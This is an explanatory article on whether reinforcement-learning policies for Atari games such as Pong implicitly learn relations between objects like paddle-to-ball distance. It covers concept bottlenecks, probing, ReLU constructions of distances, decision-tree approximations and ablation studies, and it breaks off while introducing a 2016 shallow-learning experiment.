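# Do reinforcement learning policies learn relations between objects without being made to expose them?

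## What does it mean for a policy to learn a relation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. Sometimes it also receives a reward, a number that scores how things are going. The agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to its next action. Here the policy is usually a neural network, a stack of layers that each compute weighted sums and apply a simple non-linear function to them. Training sets the weights. The network's activations are the numbers its layers produce between observation and action.

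Many of the experiments use Atari 2600 video games. The simplest is Pong, in which the player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. Good play depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle, but most policies neither receive this relative position as input nor have to output it. It is hard to tell whether they still compute it internally, partly because "learning a relation" can mean several things.

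These studies usually train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). In each round, the current policy plays for a while, and the algorithm then makes several passes over the recorded experience, changing the weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. For each recorded action, it calculates the ratio r of the action's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, and estimates how much better the action did than expected (the advantage, A). It maximizes the average of min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than a fifth doesn't increase this objective any further in that round, which discourages large changes to the policy after a single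 batch.

No term in that formula refers to a ball, a paddle or the gap between them. The game's only guidance is the reward, which is rare in Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a player acting at random needs about 2,230 steps on average to earn one. If training leads the network's activations to encode the gap, that is because encoding it helped to win points or came along with something else that did.

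### Pixels, objects and relations

A policy can receive the game as pixels or as an object-centric state. The standard input is pixels from the last four frames in black and white, each shrunk to 84 by 84, which makes 28,224 brightness values and no positions. An object-centric state lists the objects in the scene with properties such as type, position and velocity. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) released a version of the Atari games that supplies such lists, either by picking objects out of the image by colour or, much faster, by reading them from the emulated console's memory. They trained PPO agents on only the horizontal and vertical positions of the moving objects in the last two frames. Pong has three moving objects, the ball and the two paddles, so its input is twelve numbers. On the eight games they tried, these agents did at least as well as agents trained on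 pixels.

An object-centric state spares the policy from having to detect objects in pixels, but it does not include the relations between them. A relation is a quantity that depends on two or more objects. For example, suppose that in Pong the paddle is at y = 120 and the ball is at y = 104, measured in pixels down from the top of the screen. The signed distance is the paddle's coordinate minus the ball's, 120 − 104 = 16, so the ball is 16 pixels above the paddle. Alignment means that the two coordinates differ by less than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 8 pixels, the paddle and ball are not aligned, and if the ball is flying level, the paddle should move up. If the ball were at y = 114 instead, the signed distance would be 6 and they would be aligned.

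The tolerance of 8 is half the paddle's height of 16 pixels, so if both positions mark the objects' centres, a ball less than 8 pixels above or below the paddle's centre will hit it. But Delfosse and colleagues note that only the outer 3 pixels at each end of the paddle give a shot steep enough to be likely to beat the opponent. Ignoring the ball's size, a policy should therefore aim for a signed distance of roughly 5 to 8 pixels in either direction to score, and a relation that is only "aligned or not" is too coarse to pick out that range.

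The right move depends on the heights of both the paddle and the ball. If the ball is at 104, the paddle should move up from 120 but down from 90. A paddle at 120 with a ball at 104 and a paddle at 70 with a ball at 54 have the same signed distance, 16, so the right move is the same in both states. A policy that has learned the relation should treat them alike. In principle, a policy could earn the same score without learning the relation. The paddle has a range of about 156 pixels, and if the ball's range is about the same, there are some 24,000 combinations of heights. A large enough network could store the right move for each patch of that grid without ever subtracting one height from the other.

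### Labels, formulas and architectures

Some researchers build the relations in rather than leaving them to training. Their template is the concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named quantities through which a model's information is meant to pass before the model decides. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern image networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model has the form f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to a list of named concepts and f predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays, g predicts ten quantities that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs, and f predicts the severity of arthritis from them. For bird photographs, g predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and f uses them to choose among 200 species.

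Converting an ordinary network into a bottleneck model takes little engineering. The designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a penalty whenever a unit departs from its concept's label, but this requires labels for every concept on the training examples. A user can then overwrite a concept at test time, for example by marking a bone spur as absent, and see whether the answer changes. The bottleneck models did slightly better than a standard network on the x-rays and slightly worse on the birds, where the best of them misclassified 19.9 per cent of photographs, compared with 17.5 per cent for the standard network.

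Koh and colleagues also tested whether a standard network learns the same concepts without concept labels. A linear readout from the standard bird network got 9.3 per cent of the attributes wrong, about three times the error of the bottleneck models. So networks trained without concept labels do not reliably represent useful concepts in an easily readable form. It is unclear how far this carries over to Pong, because a bird classifier can use many visual cues other than the named attributes, while a Pong player has fewer substitutes for knowing where the ball is.

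The definition of a concept bottleneck needs the word "meant" because *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that several studies have shown undesired information leaking through the named layer. For example, a unit labelled "bone spur" outputs a graded number, and its exact value can carry more information than whether a bone spur is present.

An explicit relation layer is a concept bottleneck whose entries include named relations between objects. Delfosse and colleagues built one for Atari in agents called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. An object detector turns the most recent frames into an object-centric state. A relation extractor then applies functions to these objects, including the distance along each axis, the straight-line distance and the point where one object's path passes closest to another. Some of the functions instead give the speed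 or colour of a single object, which are not relations in the sense used here. Finally, an action selector maps the resulting list of numbers to a move. In the Pong state above, the detector outputs a paddle at 120 and a ball at 104, the extractor outputs a vertical distance of 16, and a sensible selector moves the paddle up.

The researchers first train the action selector as a small neural network, using PPO. They then distil it into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that imitates the network's choices, so that a person can read the reason for a move. In the game Skiing, for example, one of their trees steers right because the signed distance from the skier to the left flag is greater than 15 pixels.

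The SCoBots extractor can also pass on raw positions alongside the relations, so the action selector can choose actions without using the relations. The experiments took their object lists from OCAtari instead of training a detector, so only the action selector was trained. A programmer had already defined vertical distance as one coordinate minus another, and training determined which distances to use and where to set the thresholds. A high score for a SCoBots agent therefore shows that relations are useful inputs to a policy, but it is no evidence that a policy would have found them itself.

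Koh and colleagues' models, by contrast, do learn their concepts, but from labels that someone has to provide. Relations can be learned this way too. One of the knee concepts, joint space narrowing, is in effect a judgement about the distance between two bones.

A network's design can also help it compare objects without naming any relation. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a self-attention module, which compares every item in a set with every other. The items are small regions of the image, each tagged with its coordinates. From each region the network computes three lists of numbers, called a "query", a "key" and a "value". Multiplying one region's query with another's key gives a score for how much the other region matters to it, and the region then receives a mixture of all the values, weighted by those scores. The network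 applies the same function to every pair of regions, however far apart they are. The researchers give the example of a ball that is to the left of a square whether a centimetre or a kilometre separates them. The architecture makes relations such as "left of" easy to learn without specifying any of them, so the researchers have to find out afterwards which ones the network learned.

A plain network trained by reward is not given relations, trained on labels for them or required to output them. If it still computes a relation internally, that relation is implicit.

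### Decoded, computed, acted on

The claim that a policy has implicitly learned a relation has three versions, which need different evidence. The weakest is that someone can decode the relation from the network's activations. A stronger version is that the network computes the relation, and the strongest is that the policy acts on it.

Decoding uses a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a frozen network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the use of probes on language models, and the method applies directly to policies. For Pong, one would record the trained policy's activations and the true signed distance at each frame of play, fit a linear formula that predicts the distance from the activations, and test it on frames not used for fitting. Accurate predictions on those frames would show that the activations contain information about the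 distance.

A relation that a probe decodes from a policy may already have been present in the input. When a policy receives an object-centric state, the signed distance is one input minus another, so a linear probe could recover it perfectly from the raw input. Relations are harder to decode from pixels, but the concern remains. Belinkov reports several studies in which probes decoded a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A claim that the network computes a relation therefore requires the probe to do clearly better on the trained network than on either the raw input or the same network before training.

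The choice of relation also matters for linear probes. On a graph of paddle height against ball height, the aligned states form a diagonal band, which no single straight line can separate from the regions on both sides. A linear probe on the raw coordinates must therefore fail at alignment, though it succeeds at signed distance. If the same kind of probe succeeds at alignment on a hidden layer of the trained network, and does much worse on an untrained copy, then training has made alignment easier to decode linearly.

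Even if a probe can decode a relation from a policy's activations, the policy may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the network's output. This could easily happen in Pong. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so a probe could estimate the distance to the ball even if the network tracked only the opponent. The estimate would be accurate for as long as the opponent kept following the ball.

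To show that a policy acts on a relation, researchers have to intervene and observe how its behaviour changes. One option is to intervene inside the network. Internal ablation disables units or directions to see whether the policy plays worse. Steering replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction, such as one that a probe found for signed distance, and α sets the strength of the push. If pushing towards "ball above" makes the paddle rise in states where it would have stayed put, the direction influences the action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accepts steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because one push can disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the network does not normally use.

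The other option is to alter the scene, for example by moving the ball 20 pixels and leaving everything else in place, and check whether the paddle responds as the new signed distance requires. This tests the policy's behaviour directly and needs no access to the activations. By itself, though, it cannot distinguish a policy that subtracts one height from the other from a policy that memorized the grid of heights patch by patch, because the second would also respond correctly, at least in the parts of the grid it met in training.

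Input ablation is a different test from internal ablation. It means training an agent without some of its inputs to see whether it needs them. If a network plays as well without a column of distances as with it, the network may be computing the distances itself, or it may have found a way to play that does not need them. Input ablation therefore measures how much supplying a relation helps, but does not show what the network does without it.

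The dispute in this literature began when Delfosse and colleagues ran such a test. Removing the relations hurt their decision trees far more often than their neural networks, and they concluded that a network can recompute relations implicitly. Later work used anchor-relative coordinates, which measure positions and velocities from a chosen object instead of a fixed corner of the scene, and found that giving a network relative positions still helps a great deal.

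## Why can a neural network compute a relation that a decision tree cannot?

Delfosse and colleagues add that a decision tree, unlike a network, cannot recompute missing relations, though they allow that a tree may rediscover some of them. This claim is about what each model can compute from coordinates, regardless of training, so we can use arithmetic to determine how far it holds.

### Building distances out of weighted sums

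Each unit in a network adds a constant, called the bias, to its weighted sum before applying its non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Suppose a network receives the heights of the paddle and the ball, y_p and y_b. A unit with weight +1 on the first and −1 on the second computes the signed distance d = y_p − y_b. The ReLU replaces negative values of d with 0, so the network needs a second unit with the weights reversed. With the paddle at 120 and the ball at 104, the first unit outputs 16 and the second outputs 0. Subtracting the second output from the first gives d, and adding them gives its absolute value |d|.

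Detecting alignment takes one more layer, in which a unit computes ReLU(1 − |d|/τ), where τ is the tolerance. With τ set to 8 pixels, the unit outputs 0 at a distance of 16, 0.25 at a distance of 6, and 1 when the two objects are level. Any positive output means "aligned". Detecting the narrower range that wins points in Pong, 5 to 8 pixels in either direction, takes another step of the same kind. Two more ReLU units compute e, the absolute value of |d| − 6.5, and ReLU(1 − e/1.5) is then positive only when |d| is between 5 and 8 pixels.

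A policy that only has to follow the ball needs no hidden layer. If its output for "up" is d and its output for "down" is −d, the higher output always moves the paddle towards the ball.

Straight-line distance is harder, because it involves squares and a square root, and a ReLU network can only join flat pieces together. The network can still approximate it closely. If dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, the projection of the line between them onto a direction at angle θ is dx·cos θ + dy·sin θ, which is a weighted sum of the objects' coordinates. This projection equals the true distance if the direction points along the line, and is smaller otherwise. The network can therefore estimate the distance by taking the largest projection over k directions evenly spaced around a circle. One of them lies within an angle of π/k of the line, so the estimate is too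 low by at most a fraction 1 − cos(π/k), which is 7.6 per cent for 8 directions and 1.9 per cent for 16. For a ball 30 pixels across and 40 pixels up, the true distance is 50, and eight directions starting from the horizontal give 49.5. ReLU units can find the largest projection because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Comparing the projections in pairs takes three rounds for 8 directions and four for 16.

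These constructions cover most of the functions in the SCoBots relation extractor. Signed distance, velocity (the current position minus the previous one) and the midpoint between two objects are weighted sums, so a network can compute them exactly. Straight-line distance and speed need the approximation. The point of closest approach between two paths takes the most computation, because its formula multiplies and divides inputs by one another.

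### The staircase

An axis-aligned decision tree has no step that subtracts. Each test compares a single input with a threshold, for example by checking whether the paddle's coordinate is below 100.

One of the simplest relations between two coordinates is whether x1 is greater than x2. If both are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the answer changes at the diagonal of the unit square on a graph of x1 against x2. A decision tree can only cut the square vertically and horizontally, so at best it approximates the diagonal with a staircase.

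A tree can approximate the diagonal x1 = x2 by dividing the range of x1 into n strips of equal width and giving each strip one threshold on x2, halfway up the stretch of diagonal that crosses it. The tree then has 2n leaves, the end points at which it gives an answer. In each strip, the threshold and the diagonal enclose two small triangles where the tree is wrong. Their short sides have length 1/(2n), so each triangle has area 1/(8n²). The total area of error is therefore 1/(4n²) per strip and 1/(4n) across all n strips. With one strip the tree is wrong in 25 per cent of cases, and with ten strips in 2.5 per cent. Reducing the error to 1 per cent takes 25 strips and 50 leaves. A tree that could split on x1 − x2 would need only two leaves and make no errors.

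No other arrangement of single-input tests with the same number of leaves has a lower error than the staircase. Each leaf covers a rectangle and gives one answer throughout it. If the diagonal runs through the rectangle over a stretch of width w, the rectangle contains a w-by-w square around that stretch, and the leaf's answer is wrong on half of the square. The widths of all the stretches add up to 1, so with L leaves the total error is smallest when every stretch has width 1/L. That minimum is 1/(2L), the same as the staircase's error.

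In Pong, where the paddle's range is about 156 pixels, 25 strips are each a little over 6 pixels wide. The tree can give the wrong answer whenever the ball is within about 3 pixels of the paddle's level. The same steps along the edge of the scoring zone would blur a target that is only 3 pixels wide.

The number of leaves a tree needs also has an upper limit, because heights are whole numbers of pixels. If each object has 156 possible heights, a tree can compare them exactly by giving each paddle height its own strip. This takes 311 leaves, two for every paddle height except the lowest-numbered, which needs one.

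"Cannot" is too strong, because a tree with only coordinates can encode the comparison to any accuracy if it has enough leaves. Such a tree can still be fast, since a balanced tree with 50 leaves reaches an answer after about six tests. But a person reading it would find 25 separate rules of the form "if the paddle is between 100 and 106 and the ball is above 103, move up", with nothing to show that they all express one distance. The tree also has to learn each threshold from separate training examples, because the correct threshold changes from strip to strip.

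The number of leaves multiplies when a decision depends on two relations. If the player can move along both axes, the straightforward tree attaches a full copy of the splits that compare vertical positions to every leaf of the horizontal comparison. If each comparison takes 50 leaves, the whole tree has 2,500, while a tree that receives both signed distances as inputs has four. A network computes each difference once and reuses it.

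### Which trees are equivalent to networks?

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed that any ReLU network has a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs. Delfosse and colleagues cite this result as a reason for distilling their networks into trees. The equivalence appears to contradict the argument so far, because it suggests that removing the relations should hurt networks and trees alike.

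The construction uses the two states of a ReLU unit, which is either active and passes its weighted sum on unchanged, or inactive and outputs 0. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs. The tree therefore tests the units one after another, layer by layer, checking whether each unit's weighted sum is positive. For units in later layers, the weights in the test depend on which earlier units were active, so different branches use different weights. Each leaf holds the formula that the network applies for the combination of states on the path to that leaf.

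The alignment detector above is a small example. Its first two units compute ReLU(y_p − y_b) and ReLU(y_b − y_p), so the tree first tests whether y_p − y_b is greater than 0. If it is, the second unit must be inactive, so its test is redundant. The absolute distance on this branch is y_p − y_b, so the test for the alignment unit is whether 1 − (y_p − y_b)/8 is greater than 0. The other branch is the same with y_p and y_b swapped. Three units allow eight paths, but without the redundant tests the tree has only four leaves.

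Every test in that tree subtracts one height from the other. More generally, the tests in Aytekin's trees use weighted sums of the inputs. For example, his tree for a network that separates two interlocking half-moons of points starts with a test on −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95. Such trees are called oblique because their cuts can run at any angle. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, proved the equivalence explicitly for oblique trees and used it to turn trained policies into readable programs. In the other direction, *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) encodes any oblique tree as a ReLU network that makes the same decisions.

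Only an axis-aligned tree, which tests one input at a time, therefore has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. Delfosse and colleagues distilled their networks with VIPER, an algorithm that fits this kind of tree to a network's choices. Aytekin's theorem does not cover such a tree, so it does not guarantee that the tree will match the network. The relation extractor supplies y_p − y_b as an input, so a test on this one input makes a diagonal cut through the original coordinates.

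In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) took this approach without choosing the relations by hand. They plotted the decisions of a PPO network in Pong and found that some of the boundaries between them were diagonal. They then gave an ordinary tree-fitting algorithm the difference between every pair of inputs as well as the inputs themselves. These differences include signed distances and velocities, but not straight-line distances. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. In the game Seaquest, the state has 172 numbers, which make 14,706 pairs. The tree-fitting ran out of memory until the researchers removed inputs that never change, which left 54 numbers and 1,431 pairs.

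They did not use the exact equivalent tree, which can be very large. Its depth equals the number of hidden units, and each level can double the number of branches. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 units already allows 2^64 branches before pruning. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) note in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that M neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share the neurons' weights.

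In practice, policies visit far fewer of these branches. Orfanos and Lelis trained policies with 32 hidden units on eight control tasks, mostly simulated robots, and counted the combinations of active and inactive units that occurred over 100 episodes. The policies used between about 200 and 5,000 of the more than four billion possible combinations. A person would still have to read hundreds or thousands of leaves, reached through tests that mix all the inputs. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues extended the proofs and wrote a faster conversion algorithm. They also conclude that such trees are hard to interpret directly, and offer measures of each input's importance instead.

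Weighted sums can also help in a tree's leaves. Orfanos and Lelis compared trees of depth six on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. The ordinary axis-aligned trees from VIPER scored 771 on average, while their oblique trees scored 4,797. But when VIPER's trees kept their axis-aligned tests and had a weighted sum in each leaf, they scored 4,600. The same change closed only about a third of the gap on another robot, Hopper, and there was hardly any gap to close on the Swimmer robot. So when an axis-aligned tree does badly on a control task, the reason may be that its leaves can't produce graded outputs, rather than that its tests can't make diagonal cuts. The tests matter more in Pong because it offers only a few discrete moves.

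### Expressing a relation and learning it

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training on reward will find them. Two small supervised experiments show how far training can fall short of finding such weights.

In *Feed-Forward Neural Networks Need Inductive Bias to Learn Equality Relations*, Weyde and Kopparti (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units to judge whether two lists of zeros and ones were identical. In principle, two units are enough, at least for short lists. If each list is read as a binary number, two units can compute the absolute difference between the numbers, as for the paddle and the ball. The lists are equal if the difference is 0.

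Training produced neither this solution nor any other that worked on new pairs. The researchers trained the networks on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest, with lists of 2 to 100 digits. Average accuracy ranged from 37 to 75 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Wider or deeper networks did about the same. Adding hidden units fixed to compute |x − y| for each pair of digits raised accuracy to 100 per cent at every list length. Supplying the same differences as extra inputs helped less, with accuracy between 67 and 100 per cent.

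This is weak evidence about Pong. A list of ten digits spreads one quantity over ten inputs, and the network has to find a matching weight for each, while a paddle's height arrives as a single number. The training sets for the shortest lists were also tiny, since there are only four different lists of two digits. The experiment does show that a network that can express a relation will not necessarily learn it. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) draws the same distinction. It gives a formula for a one-layer network that computes equality, and treats whether networks find such a solution from finite data as a separate question.

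In the other experiment, Aytekin trained a small network to compute y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5, then converted it into a decision tree with five leaves, each holding a straight line. The five lines lack the curve's symmetry about zero, so the network had fitted the points without learning the symmetry. Above the last boundary, at x = 1, the network follows the line 3.47x − 2.83 however large x gets. At x = 5, well outside the training range, it outputs 14.5 instead of 25.

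A network that has learned to follow a ball can have the same fault. It too consists of flat pieces, each with its own weights for the paddle's and the ball's heights, and a piece computes the signed distance only if the two weights are equal and opposite. Suppose that on one piece they are 1 and −0.9, with a bias of −10.4. For a paddle at 120 and a ball at 104, the output is 16, the correct distance. For a paddle at 70 and a ball at 54, the distance is still 16, but the output is 11. If most rallies in training take place near the first position, or if an output of 11 leads to the same move as 16, the error has little effect on the reward, so training is unlikely to correct the weights.

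Trees also have trouble learning such a relation. The usual algorithms choose one split at a time, taking whichever most improves the fit by itself. If the ball and paddle count as aligned when their heights differ by at most 8 pixels, about a tenth of ball positions are aligned wherever the paddle is, except near the edges of the screen. Splitting on the paddle's height alone therefore barely separates aligned cases from unaligned ones, and the same is true of the ball's height. The algorithm has almost no signal for where to place the first split, even if a staircase of splits that would work exists.

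### When each object has its own embedding

How easily a network learns a subtraction also depends on which layer first combines the two coordinates. A plain network that receives the whole state as one list combines them in the first layer, where every unit has a weight for every coordinate. Training only has to move two of a unit's weights in opposite directions.

A transformer, by contrast, first turns each object into its own list of numbers, called an embedding or token. It then mixes the tokens through self-attention, the mechanism that Zambaldi and colleagues built into their agent. Before attention, each token depends only on its own object's properties, and the layers between attention steps also process each token separately. No unit can therefore subtract the paddle's height from the ball's until attention has combined information from their tokens.

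Each token receives a weighted average of values, with weights that add up to 1, and the network adds this average to what the token already holds. To compute the signed distance in the paddle's token, the network has to put nearly all the weight on the ball and pass on the ball's height with a minus sign, on the same scale as the paddle's height. Suppose it puts 0.9 of the weight on the ball and 0.1 on the opponent's paddle. With the player's paddle at 120, the ball at 104 and the opponent at 100, the result is 16.4 instead of 16. If the opponent is at 40, the result is 22.4, although neither the player's paddle nor the ball has moved.

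The two parts also depend on each other during training. While attention is spread over all the objects, it averages their heights, and learning to subtract that average helps little. Until the network learns to subtract, focusing attention on the ball helps less. Many transformers also rescale each token by the spread of its own numbers, which can put the two heights on different scales.

The attention weights compare objects directly, but by multiplying a query from one object by a key from another. If the query and key were the two heights, a paddle at 120 and a ball at 104 would get a score of 12,480, and a paddle at 70 and a ball at 54 would get 3,780, though the distance is 16 in both cases.

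A transformer can still subtract. For instance, with a separate embedding for each type of object, it could store the paddle's height with a plus sign, the ball's with a minus sign and the opponent's as zero. An equal average over the three tokens would then give a third of the signed distance between paddle and ball. But training has to find such an arrangement, whereas a plain network needs only two opposite weights. Anchor-relative coordinates make the subtraction unnecessary, because if the paddle is the anchor, the ball's token already contains the difference.

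## What happens when relations are removed from a policy's inputs?

Whether training finds those two opposite weights is an empirical question, and the simplest experiment that bears on it is an input ablation.

Delfosse and colleagues ran their ablation with SCoBots agents on nine Atari games: Asterix, Bowling, Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Pong, Seaquest, Skiing and Tennis. In the ablated agents, object properties went to the action selector without passing through the relation extractor. The agents received nearly perfect object coordinates from OCAtari. The action selector was a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, which the researchers trained with PPO for 20 million frames on each of three random seeds. They tested each run every 500,000 frames, kept the version that played best, and scored it on 20 new episodes. They then used VIPER to distill the networks into decision trees.

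Removing the extractor had "a significant impact" on the networks in only one game, Seaquest, but it made the decision trees worse in six. Delfosse and colleagues show the scores for this experiment only in a bar chart and do not name the six games.

### What the ablated agents lost

Removing the extractor also removes its single-object outputs, which are each object's speed, velocity and colour name. Each object's previous position stays in the input because it counts as a property, so a network can still compute velocity exactly, while an axis-aligned tree can only approximate it. In some of the six games, the trees may have done worse because they lost velocity, which involves only one object, and not because they lost distances.

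The extractor also has a filter that passes on only the few objects closest to the player, so an agent that kept this filter would still receive some information about distances. Delfosse and colleagues list the filter among the relations, so the ablation presumably removed it. If so, some of the ablated agents also received more objects than before.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and rescues divers. The researchers trained both standard agents and "guided" agents, from which they pruned any inputs they considered unnecessary. For Seaquest they pruned every relation, leaving only each object's type, orientation, and current and previous positions. The guided agent averaged 2,411 points, while the unguided agent, which had all the relations, averaged 1,055. The guided agent also lacked colour values, so we can't tell how much removing the relations affected the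 score, but the result gives little reason to think that an agent needs them as inputs to play Seaquest.

It also means that the ablated Seaquest agents cannot have been guided, since guided agents had no relations left to remove. Delfosse and colleagues do not say whether the "impact" on the networks was a loss or a gain. The contrast with the trees suggests a loss, but in the chart's caption they call the removal harmless for networks. A gain is conceivable because Seaquest has so many pairs of objects that the full set of relations gives a small network a very long list of inputs to learn from.

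### How large a loss would three runs reveal?

Scores vary a good deal between training runs, so three runs per condition are enough to detect only large differences. Delfosse and colleagues describe no statistical test. With samples this small, a standard t-test at the 5 per cent level would find a significant difference only if the two averages differed by at least about 2.3 standard deviations. The true difference would have to be about 3.1 standard deviations for the test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

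The unguided agents' published scores indicate roughly how large a drop would have to be to count as significant in each game, if the spreads are standard deviations between runs and the ablated agents vary about as much. In Pong, the spread is 1.9 points, so a drop of 4.3 points would be significant. That is 12 per cent of the gap between random play and a human player, so the test is reasonably sensitive. In Kangaroo, the average is 2,777 and the spread is 1,332. The average would have to fall by about 3,020, so even an agent that scored zero would not differ significantly. In Bowling, the test would also miss a drop to the level of random play.

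In Skiing, the unguided agents scored −23,004 on average, worse than the −17,098 of random play. If the ablation used these agents, it could not have shown a loss of skill, because they had none.

So the finding that networks kept their scores in eight of nine games rules out a large loss only in games with stable scores, such as Pong. It provides almost no evidence about Kangaroo or Bowling. The trees' losses in six games are more informative, because an effect must be large to show up in so few runs. However, the researchers write only that the trees' scores deteriorated, so they may not have applied the same standard to both kinds of model.

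### Why equal scores do not prove that the network rebuilt the relation

Even if the networks played as well without the relations in most games, this would show only that they did not need the relations as inputs. Delfosse and colleagues inferred that the networks recomputed the relations, but did not test this by training a probe or intervening on the activations.

An experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) shows how this inference can fail. One PPO agent received a list of object properties, such as position and size, with no relations. It learned to win Pong 21–0, but lost 0–21 when the researchers tested it on a version in which the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. The distance between the ball and the player's paddle matters just as much in this version, so the agent cannot have been relying on that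 distance alone. Another agent, which received images with the background blanked out, scored 21 in the original game and 20 when the opponent stopped moving. The two agents must have relied on different information, even though they had the same score in training.

The ablated Pong agents could have had the same fault. If they received the opponent's position, they could have kept their score by comparing their own paddle with the opponent's. The guided Pong agents could not do this, because their inputs left out the opponent. If the ablated agents were guided, an equal score would mean the network combined the heights of the ball and its own paddle in some way. It could still have done so with separate rules for different parts of the screen, rather than one subtraction that works everywhere.

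The trees provide better evidence that the networks combined coordinates. An ablated tree presumably imitates a network that also had no relations among its inputs. Removing relations made the trees worse in six games and the networks worse in at most one, so in at least five games the network apparently kept its score while the tree failed to copy its play. An axis-aligned tree can easily copy a network that uses one coordinate at a time, so these failures suggest that the networks' choices depended on combinations of coordinates. Those combinations could be distances, but they could also be velocities, and the small number of runs weakens this argument too.

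Final scores also don't show how quickly the agents learned. Two agents can have the same score after 20 million frames even if one took five times as long to reach it. Weyde and Kopparti's networks learned equality reliably only with the differences built in, which is a reason to expect the agents' learning speeds to differ. The later results with anchor-relative coordinates are another reason not to generalize from these nine games.

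The ablation also does not show what happens in a network that plays from pixels. Such a network has to locate the ball and the paddle before it can compare them, and errors in the two positions can add up. Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect inputs by making the detector miss 5 per cent of objects and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to each coordinate. If the errors are independent, a signed distance between two objects then has an error of about 4.2 pixels, which is more than the width of the scoring zone at each end of the Pong paddle. The networks still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But the researchers tested noisy inputs only in networks that had the relation extractor.

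### Small trees with and without differences

Kohler and colleagues ran a closer test of what trees gain from relations. Their pairwise-difference method, INTERPRETER, fits ten trees in succession. After the first, each round runs the latest tree for 10,000 steps, records the action the original network would have taken in each state the tree reached, and fits a new tree to all the data so far. The method then keeps the tree with the best score. A limit on the number of nodes, which are the tests and end points of the tree, keeps the tree small enough to read.

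With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games. In Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough to beat the networks. When the researchers repeated the procedure without the differences, so that each test could use only one coordinate, no tree came close to the network's score, even at the largest sizes they tried.

The limit on tree size contributes to this result. A tree with 64 nodes has about 32 leaves. If it used all of them for a staircase comparing the ball's height with the paddle's, the staircase would have 16 strips, each nearly 10 pixels wide. The tree could then be wrong whenever the ball was within about 5 pixels of the paddle's level, and it would have no leaves left for anything else, such as the ball's horizontal position.

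The differences that the trees used most also vary from game to game. Among the 16-node trees, the most important input in Pong was the vertical distance between the paddle and the ball, and in Asterix it was the vertical distance to the item to be collected. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it was the chicken's own vertical speed. This supports the suspicion that some of the losses in the SCoBots ablation came from missing velocities, because Freeway was one of the nine games, and removing the extractor there removes the chicken's speed from the tree's inputs as well as its distance from the cars.

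In one of the Pong trees, which scored 15.5, the first test compares the signed distance between paddle and ball with a threshold, and two later tests compare the same distance with other thresholds. Another test subtracts the ball's vertical coordinate from its horizontal one, which divides the screen along a diagonal. This helps the tree choose a move, but it is not a relation between objects. An algorithm that can choose any difference will pick those that improve the fit, so some of its tests may have no obvious meaning to a person.

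Trees given the differences did not always match the network. In Tennis, where the players move along both axes and change ends, no tree with up to 64 nodes did. Kohler and colleagues then fitted one 32-node tree for play above the net and another for play below it, and added a single test that selected the tree by comparing the player's vertical position with the opponent's. The pair did better than one 64-node tree, probably because the right response to a given distance changes when the player changes ends.

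The plot with the diagonal boundaries is this study's most useful evidence about what networks learn, because that PPO network's inputs did not include differences between coordinates. The plot shows directly that the network's choices in Pong depended on combinations of coordinates, at least in the parts of the game that the researchers plotted. The trees' scores are less direct evidence, because a tree can score as well as a network without making the same choices. Some trees beat the networks they were copying, so they must have played differently.

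### Adding relations to a learner with no hidden layers

An older experiment instead added relations to a learner that could not compute them. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) investigated why the deep Q-network (DQN), the best-known Atari player of its time, had done so much better than earlier programs. DQN takes in pixels and estimates how much reward will follow each action. Liang and colleagues estimated the same quantity with a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, and set the weights with a learning algorithm called Sarsa(λ).

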